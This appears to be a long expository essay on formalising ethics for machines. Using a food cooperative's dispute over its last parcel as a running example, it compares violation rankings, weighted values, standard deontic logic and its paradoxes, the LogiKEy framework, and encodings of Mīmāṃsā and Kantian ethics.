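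When every available action violates a property marked strict, Drechsler and Plump intend the program to report that none is acceptable. Their printed comparison routine instead ignores the mark and compares the ordinary counts. Silva Junior and colleagues similarly distinguish hard ethics, such as safety requirements, which nobody may trade away, from soft ethics, such as privacy and autonomy, which people may balance in context. In their approach, people settle the conflicts that the system cannot.

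Nobody other than its two authors appears to have published a trial of Formal Raising as of December 2026, and their evidence consists of short worked examples. They acknowledge the main condition on any result, which is that the yes-or-no answers given to the program must be right. If someone describes a manipulative message as honest advice, the program will correctly carry out a comparison based on that false description.

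### The last parcel, in code

The cooperative's three norms fit this scheme easily. Giving the parcel to Asha violates the promise to Ben and the prior claim of those who worked. Giving it to Ben violates the norm that nobody should go hungry. If the members put hunger at level 100 and the other two norms at level 50, Asha gets the parcel, because her option has no violations at level 100 and Ben's has one. If they put promises at the top instead, Ben gets it. He also gets it if they mark promises as strict, however hungry Asha is.

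Drechsler and Plump's illustrative ranking would not settle the dispute, because the result depends on how the violation test defines "serious harm". The ranking puts "avoid serious harm" at 90 and "commitments" at 30, the lowest priority on the list. If missing dinner counts as serious physical harm, Asha wins. If it doesn't, nothing on the list covers hunger, and Ben wins because of the promise.

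Now suppose the members consider all three norms important and put them on one level instead of ranking them. The program counts two violations against giving the parcel to Asha and one against giving it to Ben, so Ben gets it. Then a member argues that the promise and the workers' claim are one idea, that people should get what they have earned, and merges them into a single property. The count is now one each, and the case is undecided. In response, another member splits the hunger norm in two: nobody should go to bed hungry, and nobody should go hungry while the cooperative has food. Giving the parcel to Ben violates both, so Asha gets it.

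| Properties, all on one level | Violations if Asha gets it | Violations if Ben gets it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger; promise; workers' claim | 2 | 1 | Ben |
| Hunger; what people have earned | 1 | 1 | Undecided |
| Hungry at bedtime; hungry while there is food; what people have earned | 1 | 2 | Asha |

Splitting and merging norms has led the program to produce every possible result, even though no member has changed their mind about hunger, work or promises. June Ku's program for combining people's preferences had a related fault, where splitting one outcome into two changed the winner.

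Sometimes there is a correct division. If the cooperative promised Ben the parcel because he had worked, then counting both the promise and the work probably counts one reason twice. If it made the promise for some other reason, such as to make up for an earlier mistake, Ben has two separate grounds for complaint. The members may know why the cooperative made the promise, but the three properties don't record the reason.

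A complete ranking avoids most of the problem. With one property on each level, a duplicate changes nothing, because either the original has already decided the case or it has tied, and then the copy ties too. Every property in Drechsler and Plump's C program has its own priority, so the problem never arises in their examples. It returns whenever people rank two norms equally, and people who have not yet agreed on a ranking are likely to put many norms on the same level.

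### Asking and explaining

The simplest use of an encoding is to find out what someone ought to do now. Troquard and colleagues query their Prolog program for every current obligation, and it prints sentences such as "I have the obligation to open curtains". They also proved that such queries can be very hard to answer in the worst case, and no known method is fast for every set of rules. Small sets cause no trouble in practice. The exercise robot, with nine rules, took an average of 76 milliseconds to produce an obligation after a change in conditions.

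People can also check whether the rules conflict in any situation, though the answer is harder to read. Silva Junior and colleagues show a report for a patient who withdraws consent to full monitoring while sensors are tracking their vital signs outdoors. One rule then requires the system to stop, while another requires it to continue. The report lists both rules, and the writers can trace them back to the goals of respecting consent and monitoring health.

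Other reports are less helpful. According to *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025), people without technical training find the counterexamples from one SLEEC checker difficult to interpret, so the tool uses a language model to explain them. Kolyakov and colleagues shortened the reports instead. Their older version listed every sensor reading at every moment, although a typical set of rules used about 25 readings and only a few mattered. When they removed the rest, a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved the problems faster. The test had only these four participants, and some of the time saved came from the new version's automatic code completion.

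Unlike a written exception, an explanation from Formal Raising shows when a duty has been overridden. Suppose the cooperative gives the parcel to Asha. If its promise rule has an exception for hunger, the record shows that nobody broke a promise. In Formal Raising, the record shows that the cooperative broke its promise to Ben and that hunger had a higher priority. The members might well conclude that they owe Ben an apology or the next parcel. Duties that arise from breaking other duties are a source of paradox in deontic logic. Formal Raising does not derive such duties, but it does record the broken promise that would give rise to one.

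Explaining the decision, though, could break one of the cooperative's own norms, because the reason is that Asha is hungry and members are not supposed to disclose anyone's hardship. If Ben asks why he lost the parcel, a program with Drechsler and Plump's priorities could compare the possible replies. A false reason would violate truthfulness (priority 50), and the true reason would violate privacy (priority 40). Declining to say violates neither, so the program declines. But the program can only choose among the actions it has been given, so if whoever set it up forgot to list declining, it would tell Ben the truth about Asha.

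### Values as a taxonomy

A value such as fairness lacks the fairly clear tests that come with norms about promises and parcels. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) proposes a way to supply them. The project with doctors at the Hospital del Mar is based on this framework, which represents a value as a taxonomy, a diagram that runs from a general idea at the top, through more specific ideas, to properties at the bottom that a program can check.

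One example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A group of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they did not want members who always asked for help and never offered it. This did not suit a group that supported older people, who would mostly ask for help. That group understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Both ideas now sit under "fairness" in the taxonomy, and each group gives the properties below them a weight from −1 to 1. A negative weight means opposition, and zero removes the property from that group's version. When the mothers saw the other group's idea, they liked it and gave it weight as well.

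The properties can also change with experience. At first, the app might measure give and take by how often a member was chosen to help. But some members volunteer repeatedly and are never picked, so the app would stop them from asking for help. Counting offers instead of completed tasks solves this.

Osman and d'Inverno expect the members to agree on the general ideas and engineers to define the properties. That second step can go badly wrong, and their own paper contains an example, presumably a slip. The mothers thought people should not ask for more help than they offer, but the printed formula counts a member's behaviour as fair when requests divided by offers come to more than 1, which rewards the greedy members the mothers were worried about. The formula for degrees of fairness also gives members higher scores the more they ask relative to what they offer. A reader who knows what the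 mothers wanted can spot the error, but a program that checks for contradictions would not find it, because a reversed definition of fairness is still consistent.

The framework scores a whole community by multiplying how well each property is satisfied by its importance, adding up the results and dividing by the number of properties. In the published example, give and take has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, while even division of work has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9. The score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475.

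Because the formula divides by the number of properties, a community can lower its score by meeting an extra standard. Suppose it adds a third property of minor importance, 0.1, and satisfies it completely, while doing as well as before on the first two. Its score falls from (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475 to (0.5 + 0.45 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.35. Dividing by the total importance would avoid this particular result. Osman and d'Inverno leave the choice of formula open, so this is a flaw in the example more than in the taxonomy.

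### Ranking and weighting

Unlike a ranking, weights like these let small considerations add up to outweigh a larger one. Suppose hunger has a weight of 5, the promise 3 and the workers' claim 1. Giving the parcel to Asha then carries a penalty of 4 and giving it to Ben a penalty of 5, so Asha gets it. If the workers' claim rises to 3, the penalty for choosing Asha becomes 6, so Ben gets it. In a ranking with hunger at the top, no number of broken promises could outweigh one hungry evening. Some members may believe that. Others would probably put the promises first at some point, for example if the cooperative had to break its word to fifty people to spare one person a late dinner, and a ranking cannot express their view.

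Weights are also easy to adapt to circumstances. In the lighting program of Dennis and colleagues, being able to see adds 10 to an option's score and using electricity subtracts 1. On a dark evening, switching the lights on scores 9 and leaving them off scores 0, so the program switches them on. By day people can see anyway, so leaving the lights off scores 10 and switching them on scores 9. At night the value of being able to see drops to 0, and the lights stay off. A ranking that put being able to see above saving electricity would work for the evening and the day, but it would have to change for the night.

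The drawback is that everything must be valued on one scale. In *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*, van Otterlo (2018) models a self-driving car that can either hit a wall and kill its passenger or drive into the people ahead. The passenger's death counts as −30, each of three pedestrians as −10 and a baby as −20. Driving on totals −50, so the program chooses the wall. As van Otterlo notes, a model like this has to compare the values of different victims directly. Anyone can read the numbers and object to them, which is an advantage over a program that hides them, but it is hard to see what would justify −20 for a baby rather than −15 or −40.

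Weights do allow a program to deal with uncertainty. In a deliberately absurd example that van Otterlo takes from earlier work, the ethical act is equally likely to be baking a cake or killing three people. Baking earns 1 point if it is the ethical act, and killing earns 3. On average, baking is worth 0.5, killing 1.5, and asking someone first 2, so the program asks. The result depends heavily on the numbers and the options. If the program could not ask, it would kill, because its writer gave killing the larger reward. Formal Raising's yes-or-no tests do not handle probabilities, though Drechsler and Plump mention this as a possible extension.

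Splitting a norm need not change a weighted verdict if people split its weight too. If the members merge the promise and the workers' claim and give the merged property a weight of 4, Asha still wins by 4 to 5. If they choose a new weight without considering the old ones, the problem of the three properties comes back. In the lighting program, safety is worth 50. A designer who gave each of six rooms its own "can see" value of 10 would make a well-lit house worth more than a safe one, probably without meaning to.

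The members of the cooperative are unlikely to have numerical weights in mind. They may find it easier to say who should get the parcel, and a program can try to infer the weights from many such choices. If they all choose Asha, and the weights simply add up, that one choice shows only that hunger weighs more than the promise and the workers' claim combined. If those two add up to 4, hunger could weigh 5 or 500.

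## What does deontic logic contribute, and where does it fail?

Programs such as Formal Raising choose between actions by counting or weighing violations. Deontic logic supplies rules for working out whether one obligation follows from another, which these programs do not do. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal system in 1926, but Karl Menger later showed that in Mally's system something ought to be the case exactly when it is the case, which makes "ought" redundant. Georg Henrik von Wright proposed the first plausible system in 1951, and logicians developed it into what they now call standard deontic logic (SDL).

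### Standard deontic logic

SDL adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic. O*p* means "it ought to be that *p*". Permission is the absence of a duty to the contrary, so P*p* is short for ¬O¬*p*, and *p* is forbidden when O¬*p* holds. The system has one new rule and two axioms:

- Necessitation: if *p* is a logical truth, then O*p*.
- K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and it ought to be that *p*, then it ought to be that *q*.
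- D: ¬(O*p* ∧ O¬*p*). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Logicians usually explain these rules with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. O*p* is true when *p* is true in every ideal world. This resembles Leibniz's definition of the obligatory as what is necessary for a virtuous person, with ideal worlds in place of the person. Logical truths hold in every world, so they hold in the ideal ones. If *p* → *q* and *p* both hold in every ideal world, so does *q*. Axiom D amounts to assuming that at least one ideal world exists.

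In the care robot's curtain formula, "ought to open" and "ought not to open" were two unrelated letters. SDL writes them as O*open* and O¬*open*, and D lets a program detect that they conflict. D also implies that whatever is obligatory is permitted. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) gives the example of a student who is obliged to submit an assignment and is therefore permitted to submit it. First-order logic, the usual logic of "all" and "some", needs an extra axiom to reach that conclusion.

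Under necessitation, even a community with no norms has the odd duty that the parcel be delivered or not delivered. Nobody can violate this duty, so it does little harm, but it makes "nothing is obligatory" a contradiction in SDL.

### Post the letter or burn it

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross noticed that a duty to post a letter leads to a stranger one:

```
1. O post
2. post → (post or burn)          logical truth
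3. O(post → (post or burn))       from 2, by necessitation
4. O post → O(post or burn)       from 3, by K
5. O(post or burn)                from 1 and 4
```

If someone ought to post a letter, they post it in every ideal world, so "posted or burned" is also true in every ideal world. The logic therefore derives a duty to post the letter or burn it. This duty does not permit anyone to burn the letter, but in English "you ought to post it or burn it" sounds like a choice. Burning the letter also fulfils the derived duty, so a program that counted fulfilled duties would give some credit to a person who burned it.

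The paradox is fairly mild, because a programmer can stop the program from listing weakened duties. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) leaves the general step from "*p*" to "*p* or *q*" out of its reasoning software, which would otherwise keep adding statements until it crashed.

The same steps can lead to a worse conclusion, one that members would reject outright. "Hungry Asha gets a meal" implies "Asha is hungry", so if the food cooperative ought to bring about the first, SDL makes it obligatory that Asha is hungry. The encoder needs some way to treat Asha's hunger as the condition of the duty and not as part of what ought to happen.

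### The parcel that never arrived

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a more serious fault, which concerns what people should do after they have broken a duty. Suppose the cooperative ought to deliver Asha's parcel, and it ought to be that if it delivers, it tells Asha the parcel is coming. If it does not deliver, it ought not to say so. It does not deliver. These four statements sound perfectly consistent, but in SDL they are not:

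```
1. O deliver
2. O(deliver → tell)
3. not deliver → O(not tell)
4. not deliver
5. O tell                         from 1 and 2, by K
6. O(not tell)                    from 3 and 4
```

Lines 5 and 6 contradict D. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the program can now derive any duty at all.

An encoder can avoid the contradiction by moving the O in line 2 or line 3, but neither move works well. If line 2 becomes "deliver → O tell", it is true merely because the cooperative does not deliver, and "deliver → O(not tell)" would be equally true. If line 3 becomes "O(not deliver → not tell)", it already follows from line 1, as does "O(not deliver → tell)". This change also leaves line 5 in place, so the program would have the cooperative promise Asha a parcel that isn't coming. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* says that in many systems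 the translated sentences either contradict each other or break some other reasonable condition, such as being independent.

A community can hardly do without duties of this kind. People owe apologies, refunds and repairs because they, or someone else, failed to do what they should have done.

### When both duties are real

Some members may believe that the cooperative owes the last parcel to Asha and also owes it to Ben, that neither duty outranks the other, and that it wrongs somebody whatever it does. Philosophers call this a moral dilemma. To encode it, the members would write O*Asha* and O*Ben*, and add that in every world a parcel that goes to Ben does not go to Asha. K then gives O¬*Asha*, which contradicts D. (The added line matters. Without it, the ideal worlds could simply contain two parcels.)

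The obvious response is to delete D. Unfortunately, the remaining rules then make everything obligatory, including burning down the store:

```
1. O Asha
2. O(not Asha)
3. O(not Asha → (Asha → burn))    logical truth, by necessitation
4. O(Asha → burn)                 from 2 and 3, by K
5. O burn                         from 1 and 4, by K
```

Logicians call this deontic explosion. Deleting D allows the set of ideal worlds to be empty, and every statement is then true in all of them.

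A more careful repair lets people combine two duties only when they are compatible. Van der Torre and Tan analyse a puzzle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen that shows why this is not enough. From O*Asha*, Ross's step gives O(*Asha* or *burn*). This is compatible with O(not *Asha*), and together they yield a duty to burn the store. So the inference that looked merely silly in the letter example brings the explosion back. They solve this by requiring a reasoner to combine compatible duties before weakening them.

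The order preserves arguments that people want to keep. If Smith ought to join the army or do alternative service, and ought not to join the army, it seems to follow that Smith ought to do alternative service. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* draws on a survey by the logician Lou Goble, who requires that a logic allow conflicts, avoid the explosion and account for arguments like Smith's. Of the twelve logics in the survey that revise SDL's axioms, only one, along with a slight variant, meets all three requirements.

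Paraconsistent logics instead deny that a contradiction entails everything, but even that may not be enough. One of the systems in *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) can handle a weak form of dilemma but still explodes on a strong one, such as the one in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a Nazi officer forces a mother to choose which of her children will live.

### Ranking the worlds

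Many logicians deal with broken duties by replacing O*p* with a conditional obligation, O(*q*/*p*), which means that *q* ought to be the case given *p*. They rank worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal and not ideal. O(*q*/*p*) is true when *q* holds in all the best worlds where *p* holds.

For the undelivered parcel, the members might rank the possibilities from best to worst: deliver and tell Asha; deliver without telling; do neither; tell Asha and deliver nothing. The cooperative delivers and tells in the best worlds overall, and keeps quiet in the best worlds where it does not deliver. Both duties are true and they do not clash, because the first is based on the best of all the worlds and the second on the best of those without a delivery. The same method handles Asha's hunger, since "feed Asha, given that Asha is hungry" does not make hunger obligatory.

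One drawback is that duties no longer carry over automatically to more specific situations. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Horty. You ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, and if there is asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers. People conclude that the napkin rule still applies when there is asparagus. A plain ranking of worlds doesn't guarantee this, because the best worlds with asparagus might be ones where your napkin isn't on your lap.

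The ranking also implies that there ought to be no asparagus, a rule that nobody stated. Nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds overall, but everybody does in the best worlds with asparagus, so none of the best worlds overall can contain asparagus. The mistake is obvious with table manners, but it would be harder to spot if the cooperative's members forbade disclosing hardship except when a doctor needs to know. The logic would then imply that doctors ought not to need to know, and a reader might take this for one of the members' beliefs.

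Parent's repair ranks worlds in two ways, by how good they are and by how normal they are. Someone who follows the asparagus rule no longer counts as breaking the general one, so a dinner with asparagus can be as good as one without. The members would have to judge what is normal as well as what is good.

Parent also has to separate exceptions from broken duties. "Do not kill, but if you kill, do it gently" has the same form as the asparagus rules, and a program that let the more specific rule override the general one would cancel the ban on killing. Parent's test asks whether someone could obey the general rule in the situation that the specific rule describes. A diner with asparagus could still use a fork, so the asparagus rule states an exception. Someone who kills has necessarily broken the ban on killing, so the rule about killing gently covers a broken duty and the ban still applies.

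Another approach, which José Carmo and Andrew Jones have revised several times since 1997, uses axioms about which outcomes are obligatory in which contexts. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found that their 2022 version goes wrong for a student called James:

1. If James's grade is A or B, it ought to be A. If it is C or D, it ought to be C.
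2. In either case, then, it ought to be "A or C".
3. So if the grade is A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
4. A duty survives in a narrower context as long as James can still fulfil it. So if the grade is B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C", which now means C.

A student who misses an A therefore ought to get a C, even if a B is still possible. Kjos-Hanssen checked the mathematics in Lean, so the conclusion does follow from the axioms. Each axiom looks reasonable on its own, and few people asked to approve them one by one would have predicted this result.

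### Rules that are not true or false

Input/output logic represents each norm as a pair of a condition and a duty, without using possible worlds. It treats norms as instructions, not as statements that could be true or false. It takes a set of facts as input and outputs the duties those facts trigger.

In the simplest version, the fact that the cooperative did not deliver triggers two duties, to deliver and not to tell Asha that the parcel is coming. The rule "if you deliver, tell" does not apply because its condition is false, so the duties don't conflict. But before anyone has set out, this version can't derive a duty to tell Asha from the duty to deliver. Other versions can, because they feed outputs back in as inputs, but doing so also brings back the conflict.

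A constrained version then sets aside as few rules as possible until the rest are compatible. With Asha and Ben there are two ways to do this, since either duty could be dropped, so the designer has to decide what counts as an obligation. If a duty only has to be kept in one of the two ways, the cooperative has both duties. If it has to be kept in both, all that remains is a duty to give the parcel to either Asha or Ben. The right setting would depend on what the members believe about dilemmas, even though it looks like a technical option.

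Defeasible rules are best suited to exceptions. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a dog, Fido, that you ought not to kill unless it is attacking a child, in which case you ought to. To handle broken duties, the paper requires the duties its rules produce to be consistent with the facts. This prevents Chisholm's clash, but this kind of solution has a known drawback. In older logics that Parent describes, a duty vanishes as soon as someone breaks it. If the rules for a holiday cottage forbid a fence and somebody builds one, the program can no longer derive that there should be no fence, so it cannot report a violation. In the cooperative's case, there would be no broken duty to apologise for.

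*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) is even stricter, using obligations only to rule out outcomes and never as premises for further conclusions. This blocks line 5 of Chisholm's paradox, but it also prevents deriving duties from other duties, which was one reason to have a logic of obligation.

### LogiKEy

Since every repair loses something, it helps to try several on the same norms. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework and method that makes this fairly easy. Its three layers are logics at the bottom, moral or legal theories in the middle and applications on top. A user can keep the theory and change the logic underneath it.

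LogiKEy does this by translating each deontic logic into higher-order logic, which can make general statements about properties as well as about things. A sentence becomes a property that a world has or lacks. "*q* is obligatory given *p*" becomes "every world that has *p*, and is at least as good as every other world that has *p*, also has *q*". For a ranked-worlds logic called system E, the whole translation takes about 30 lines of code in the proof assistant Isabelle. The existing tool Sledgehammer then looks for proofs, and another, Nitpick, looks for a small imaginary situation that makes a set of statements true or shows that a conclusion does not follow.

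One of Benzmüller and colleagues' case studies comes from European data protection law, which requires companies to process personal data lawfully and to erase data they have processed unlawfully. They added a duty, such as a contract might create, to keep lawfully processed data, and the fact that somebody had unlawfully processed data about a European called Peter. Together, these statements have the form of Chisholm's paradox. Under SDL, Nitpick found no situation in which all of them were true, and Isabelle proved a contradiction within milliseconds. When the researchers asked whether there was a duty to kill Mary, whom none of the rules mention, Isabelle proved that there was. Under system E, Nitpick found a situation that satisfied every rule and a counterexample to the duty to kill Mary.

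*Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) applies the method to Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, a disputed argument in ethics. In population A, everyone has an excellent life. Population A+ adds people whose lives are less good but still worth living. Population B has as many people as A+, and all of them are equally well off, slightly above the average in A+ but below the level in A. Many people judge that A is better than B, that A+ is at least as good as A, and that B is better than A+.

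These judgements contradict each other if "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that whenever *a* is at least as good as *b*, and *b* as *c*, *a* is at least as good as *c*. Some philosophers have therefore given up transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller used the tools to show that weakening transitivity can be enough to avoid the contradiction, for example by ruling out only circles in which each world is strictly better than the next, but that another way of weakening it leaves the contradiction in place. They leave it to philosophers to say whether this makes Parfit's argument more or less persuasive.

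They repeated the tests with three definitions of obligation, which differ in how they treat worlds that nobody can compare. The choice of definition can matter a lot, as it does for the last parcel. Suppose the members think that giving it to either Asha or Ben is better than leaving it in the store, but cannot compare Asha's claim with Ben's.

| What is obligatory | Result for the last parcel |
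|---|---|
| Whatever holds in all worlds that are at least as good as every other | Everything is obligatory, because there are no such worlds |
| Whatever holds in all worlds that no other world beats | One of them should get it, but neither in particular |
| Whatever holds in some world and in every world at least as good as that one | Asha should get it, and Ben should get it |

Only the last definition, from the philosopher David Lewis, expresses the dilemma. If the members instead think the two outcomes are equally good, all three definitions give the middle answer, and the cooperative could toss a coin. But under Lewis's definition, duties combine reliably, as Smith's did, only if the ranking is transitive and any two worlds can be compared.

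### Work since 2025

In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) applied LogiKEy to the Act. SDL was sufficient for the article that bans certain AI practices, but not for duties such as taking corrective action when a high-risk system breaks the rules. For those, they used a logic by Carmo and Jones. For cases where one body breaks a duty and another has to respond, they tried a logic that assigns duties to particular agents. This logic seems to need infinitely many worlds, so Nitpick could not confirm that it was consistent.

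They also came across a problem with meaning. To fit Chisholm's pattern, they wrote that if a system complies, its provider "must not" take corrective action. Someone pointed out that "need not" might be more accurate, and the law probably contains no such prohibition.

Farjami and colleagues combined LogiKEy with language models. The models translated 103 short arguments, many from medical ethics, into four logics, and revised their explanations up to three times if a prover rejected them. GPT-4o using SDL did best, with 77.67% accepted. First-order logic did worst overall, though it was best for common-sense reasoning. The test measured whether a prover accepted the explanations, not whether people would accept what else the logic implies, which may explain how SDL did so well despite its paradoxes. The models also made more formal errors in the two richer deontic logics, which may partly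 explain why SDL did better than they did.

LogiKEy's developers call a translation into higher-order logic faithful if a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. This is a relation between two formal languages, and it doesn't establish that an encoding matches what a community believes. For years the developers proved faithfulness by hand. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) and *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) describe ways to have a proof assistant check it. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026) reports that this works so far for propositional and first-order modal logic, but has not yet been extended to the other logics in LogiKEy's collection.

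### Choosing a logic is a moral choice

Unlike Formal Raising, deontic logic can derive new duties from old ones, but it supplies no concepts, facts or priorities. In the data protection study, the file that defines system E contains nothing about data, consent or erasure, so Benzmüller and colleagues had to write those parts separately. They also say that LogiKEy does not remove the vagueness of legal terms. A ranked-worlds logic can use the cooperative's ranking of hunger and promises, but the members have to provide that ranking.

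The dilemma shows that the logic used in an encoding is not neutral. If the members believe that they owe the parcel to both Asha and Ben, they cannot say so in SDL without contradicting themselves. The program will report an inconsistency, and the easiest way to remove it is to delete one of the duties, but the members would then be changing their ethics to suit the software.

A defender of SDL could answer that O stands for what someone ought to do after considering everything. Asha's hunger and Ben's promise are then only reasons, which a separate operator can represent, and D applies only to the final verdict. This works well for members who think that one of the claims wins in the end. It doesn't help those who think that the cooperative does wrong either way, because it replaces their belief with a weaker one. Moral philosophers dispute whether such dilemmas exist, but axiom D rules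 them out.

LogiKEy makes it easier to switch to a different logic, but somebody still has to choose one. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto worry about assumptions that become invisible once people build on them. Their example is the convention in some mathematical libraries that 1/0 = 0. It is convenient for automatic proofs, but later users may mistake it for a mathematical truth. An encoder who picks SDL because it is simple could likewise hand later users axiom D as an unnoticed assumption. Benzmüller et al. accept that large projects have to settle on some foundation, and ask only that the choice stay visible and open to revision.

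For a list of bans that nobody has broken and that never conflict, SDL and its rivals will mostly give the same answers, apart from oddities like Ross's paradox. Their answers differ on broken duties, exceptions and dilemmas. Most members of the cooperative could say whether Ben has been wronged if Asha gets the parcel, though few will have a view on axiom D.

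## What happened when whole ethical traditions were formalised?

The Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy, which flourished from the last centuries BCE until the 20th century, studied the commands in the Vedas, the sacred texts of ancient India. Its scholars argued for centuries about principles much like axiom D. They also wrote down rules, called nyāyas, for working out what the commands require and for explaining apparent conflicts between them. Researchers have turned some of these rules into a logic. Others have encoded a principle of Immanuel Kant's and an argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Each project covers only part of its tradition, but all three started from published texts, so readers can check the code against them.

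### A logic from Sanskrit texts

*Mīmāṃsā deontic logic* (Ciabattoni, Freschi and colleagues, 2017) describes the work of three logicians and a Sanskrit scholar, Elisa Freschi. They had to infer the logic from the way Mīmāṃsā authors argue, because the texts apply it but never discuss it explicitly (Freschi, Ciabattoni and colleagues, 2017, a companion article).

Their main example was the Śyena, a sacrifice meant to kill an enemy. The Vedas forbid harming any living being, but they also tell anyone who wants to harm an enemy to perform the Śyena. In standard deontic logic, these two commands lead to a contradiction. Mīmāṃsā authors believed that the Vedas were consistent, so an encoding that produced a contradiction would misrepresent them.

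The new logic uses conditional obligations, so O(X/C) means that X is obligatory given C. The sign □ means "necessarily". There are three axioms about obligation:

```
1. If □(X → Y) and O(X/C), then O(Y/C).
2. If □(Y → not X), then O(X/C) and O(Y/C) are not both true.
3. If □(C ↔ D) and O(X/C), then O(X/D).
```

The first comes mainly from the principle that if doing X presupposes doing Y, a duty to do X also prescribes Y. The second is the "principle of the half-hen": if two purposes exclude each other, someone who ought to use a thing for one cannot at the same time have a duty to use it for the other. The third comes from a discussion of who may perform sacrifices.

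Ciabattoni and colleagues also used the texts to choose the underlying logic. The Sanskrit author Jayanta wrote that when two statements contradict each other, denying one establishes the other. The researchers took this as support for classical logic, whereas an earlier logic for the Talmud used intuitionistic logic, which does not allow that step in general. They found no similar guidance for □, because Mīmāṃsā authors did not separate necessity from certainty. To keep the system simple, they borrowed the rules for □ from S4, a standard logic of necessity.

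The first axiom seems broader than the principle behind it, because it brings back Ross's paradox, in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. Posting a letter hardly presupposes "posting it or burning it" in the way that a sacrifice presupposes lighting a fire.

### The Śyena, step by step

Ciabattoni and colleagues encode the problem in four lines:

```
O(nobody is harmed / always)
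O(perform the Śyena / you want to harm an enemy)
perform the Śyena → an enemy is harmed
an enemy is harmed → somebody is harmed
```

By the first axiom, given that you want to harm an enemy, it ought to be that somebody is harmed. This doesn't contradict the ban on harm, because the second axiom applies only to duties with the same condition. The ban's condition is "always", while the other duty's condition is "you want to harm an enemy", and no axiom carries a duty from "always" to a narrower condition. An exhaustive search found no proof of a contradiction.

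The researchers also drew up a model with eight states, which combine four possible outcomes with whether or not the person wants to harm an enemy. The outcomes are that the Śyena harms an enemy, an enemy is harmed in some other way, only someone other than an enemy is harmed, or nobody is harmed. Only one state fulfils both commands, the one where the person neither harms anyone nor wants to harm an enemy. Someone who wants to harm an enemy breaks a command whether or not they perform the sacrifice.

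Prabhākara, one of the school's chief authors, claimed that the Vedas make the Śyena obligatory without impelling anyone to perform it. The scholar Stcherbatsky dismissed this as meaningless in 1926, but it makes sense in the model, because the duty applies to anyone who wants to kill an enemy and nobody is required to want that. Another Mīmāṃsā author, Veṅkaṭanātha, treated the Śyena as the best way to kill an enemy for someone determined to break the general ban, which makes it resemble the duty to kill gently.

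The solution works only because people can avoid wanting to harm an enemy. If everyone necessarily wanted this, the two conditions would be equivalent, the third axiom would make the Śyena an unconditional duty, and the contradiction would return.

The cooperative can't avoid conflict as easily. Its members could write that the last parcel ought to go to Asha given that she is hungry, and to Ben given that they promised it to him. These rules would be consistent in the logic. But Asha can't decide to stop being hungry, as a person can stop wishing an enemy harm, and the cooperative has already made its promise. Both conditions hold, and the logic doesn't determine who gets the parcel.

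The match with Prabhākara is evidence that the encoding is faithful, since the axioms come from other passages. But the evidence isn't fully independent, because the researchers built the eight-state model around Prabhākara's own idea that a command identifies the person it addresses by what they desire. Mīmāṃsā authors offered several other explanations of the Śyena, which the encoding may not capture even if it is faithful to Prabhākara.

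The logic also covers only a small part of the tradition. The researchers had considered about 200 nyāyas, 50 of them about duties, and scholars had not yet translated all of the school's rules. *Mīmāṃsā deontic reasoning using specificity* (2020) extends the logic with prohibitions and recommendations, and settles conflicts in favour of the more specific command. That wouldn't help the cooperative, because neither "feed the hungry" nor "keep promises" is a special case of the other. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2025) formalised the school's concept of permission and applied it to a case from Sanskrit jurisprudence.

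### Kant's formula in Isabelle

Kant stated his basic moral rule, the categorical imperative, in several ways. One version, the Formula of Universal Law, requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to act on. If everyone made false promises to repay loans, for example, lenders would stop lending, so nobody could get money that way. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) added this formula as an axiom to an existing Isabelle version of Carmo and Jones's deontic logic, using about 100 lines of code.

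Singh had to choose between readings of Kant. Singh follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in representing a maxim, the principle a person acts on, as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal. The test for maxims comes from Christine Korsgaard, who rejects those that would defeat their own purpose if everyone adopted them. Suppose a mother kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Her maxim fails Korsgaard's test because she has to be alive to sleep, and if all mothers acted this way, her own mother might have killed her as a baby. On a rival reading, a maxim fails only if it would be impossible for everyone to act on it. The mother's maxim would pass that test, because killing remains possible however many people do it.

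In outline, the definitions are:

```
maxim (C, A, G)       in circumstances C, do A to achieve goal G
s wills the maxim     in every world, if C holds, s does A
effective             in every world, G is achieved exactly if s wills the maxim
not universalisable   if everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective
```

The axiom prohibits any "well-formed" maxim that is not universalisable. Singh found no discussion of the well-formedness condition in the Kantian literature and added it because the formula was inconsistent without it. The inconsistency came from maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", where the circumstances already contain the act and the goal. Singh argues that such maxims could not guide anyone's action, and presents this as a philosophical discovery made with the computer's help.

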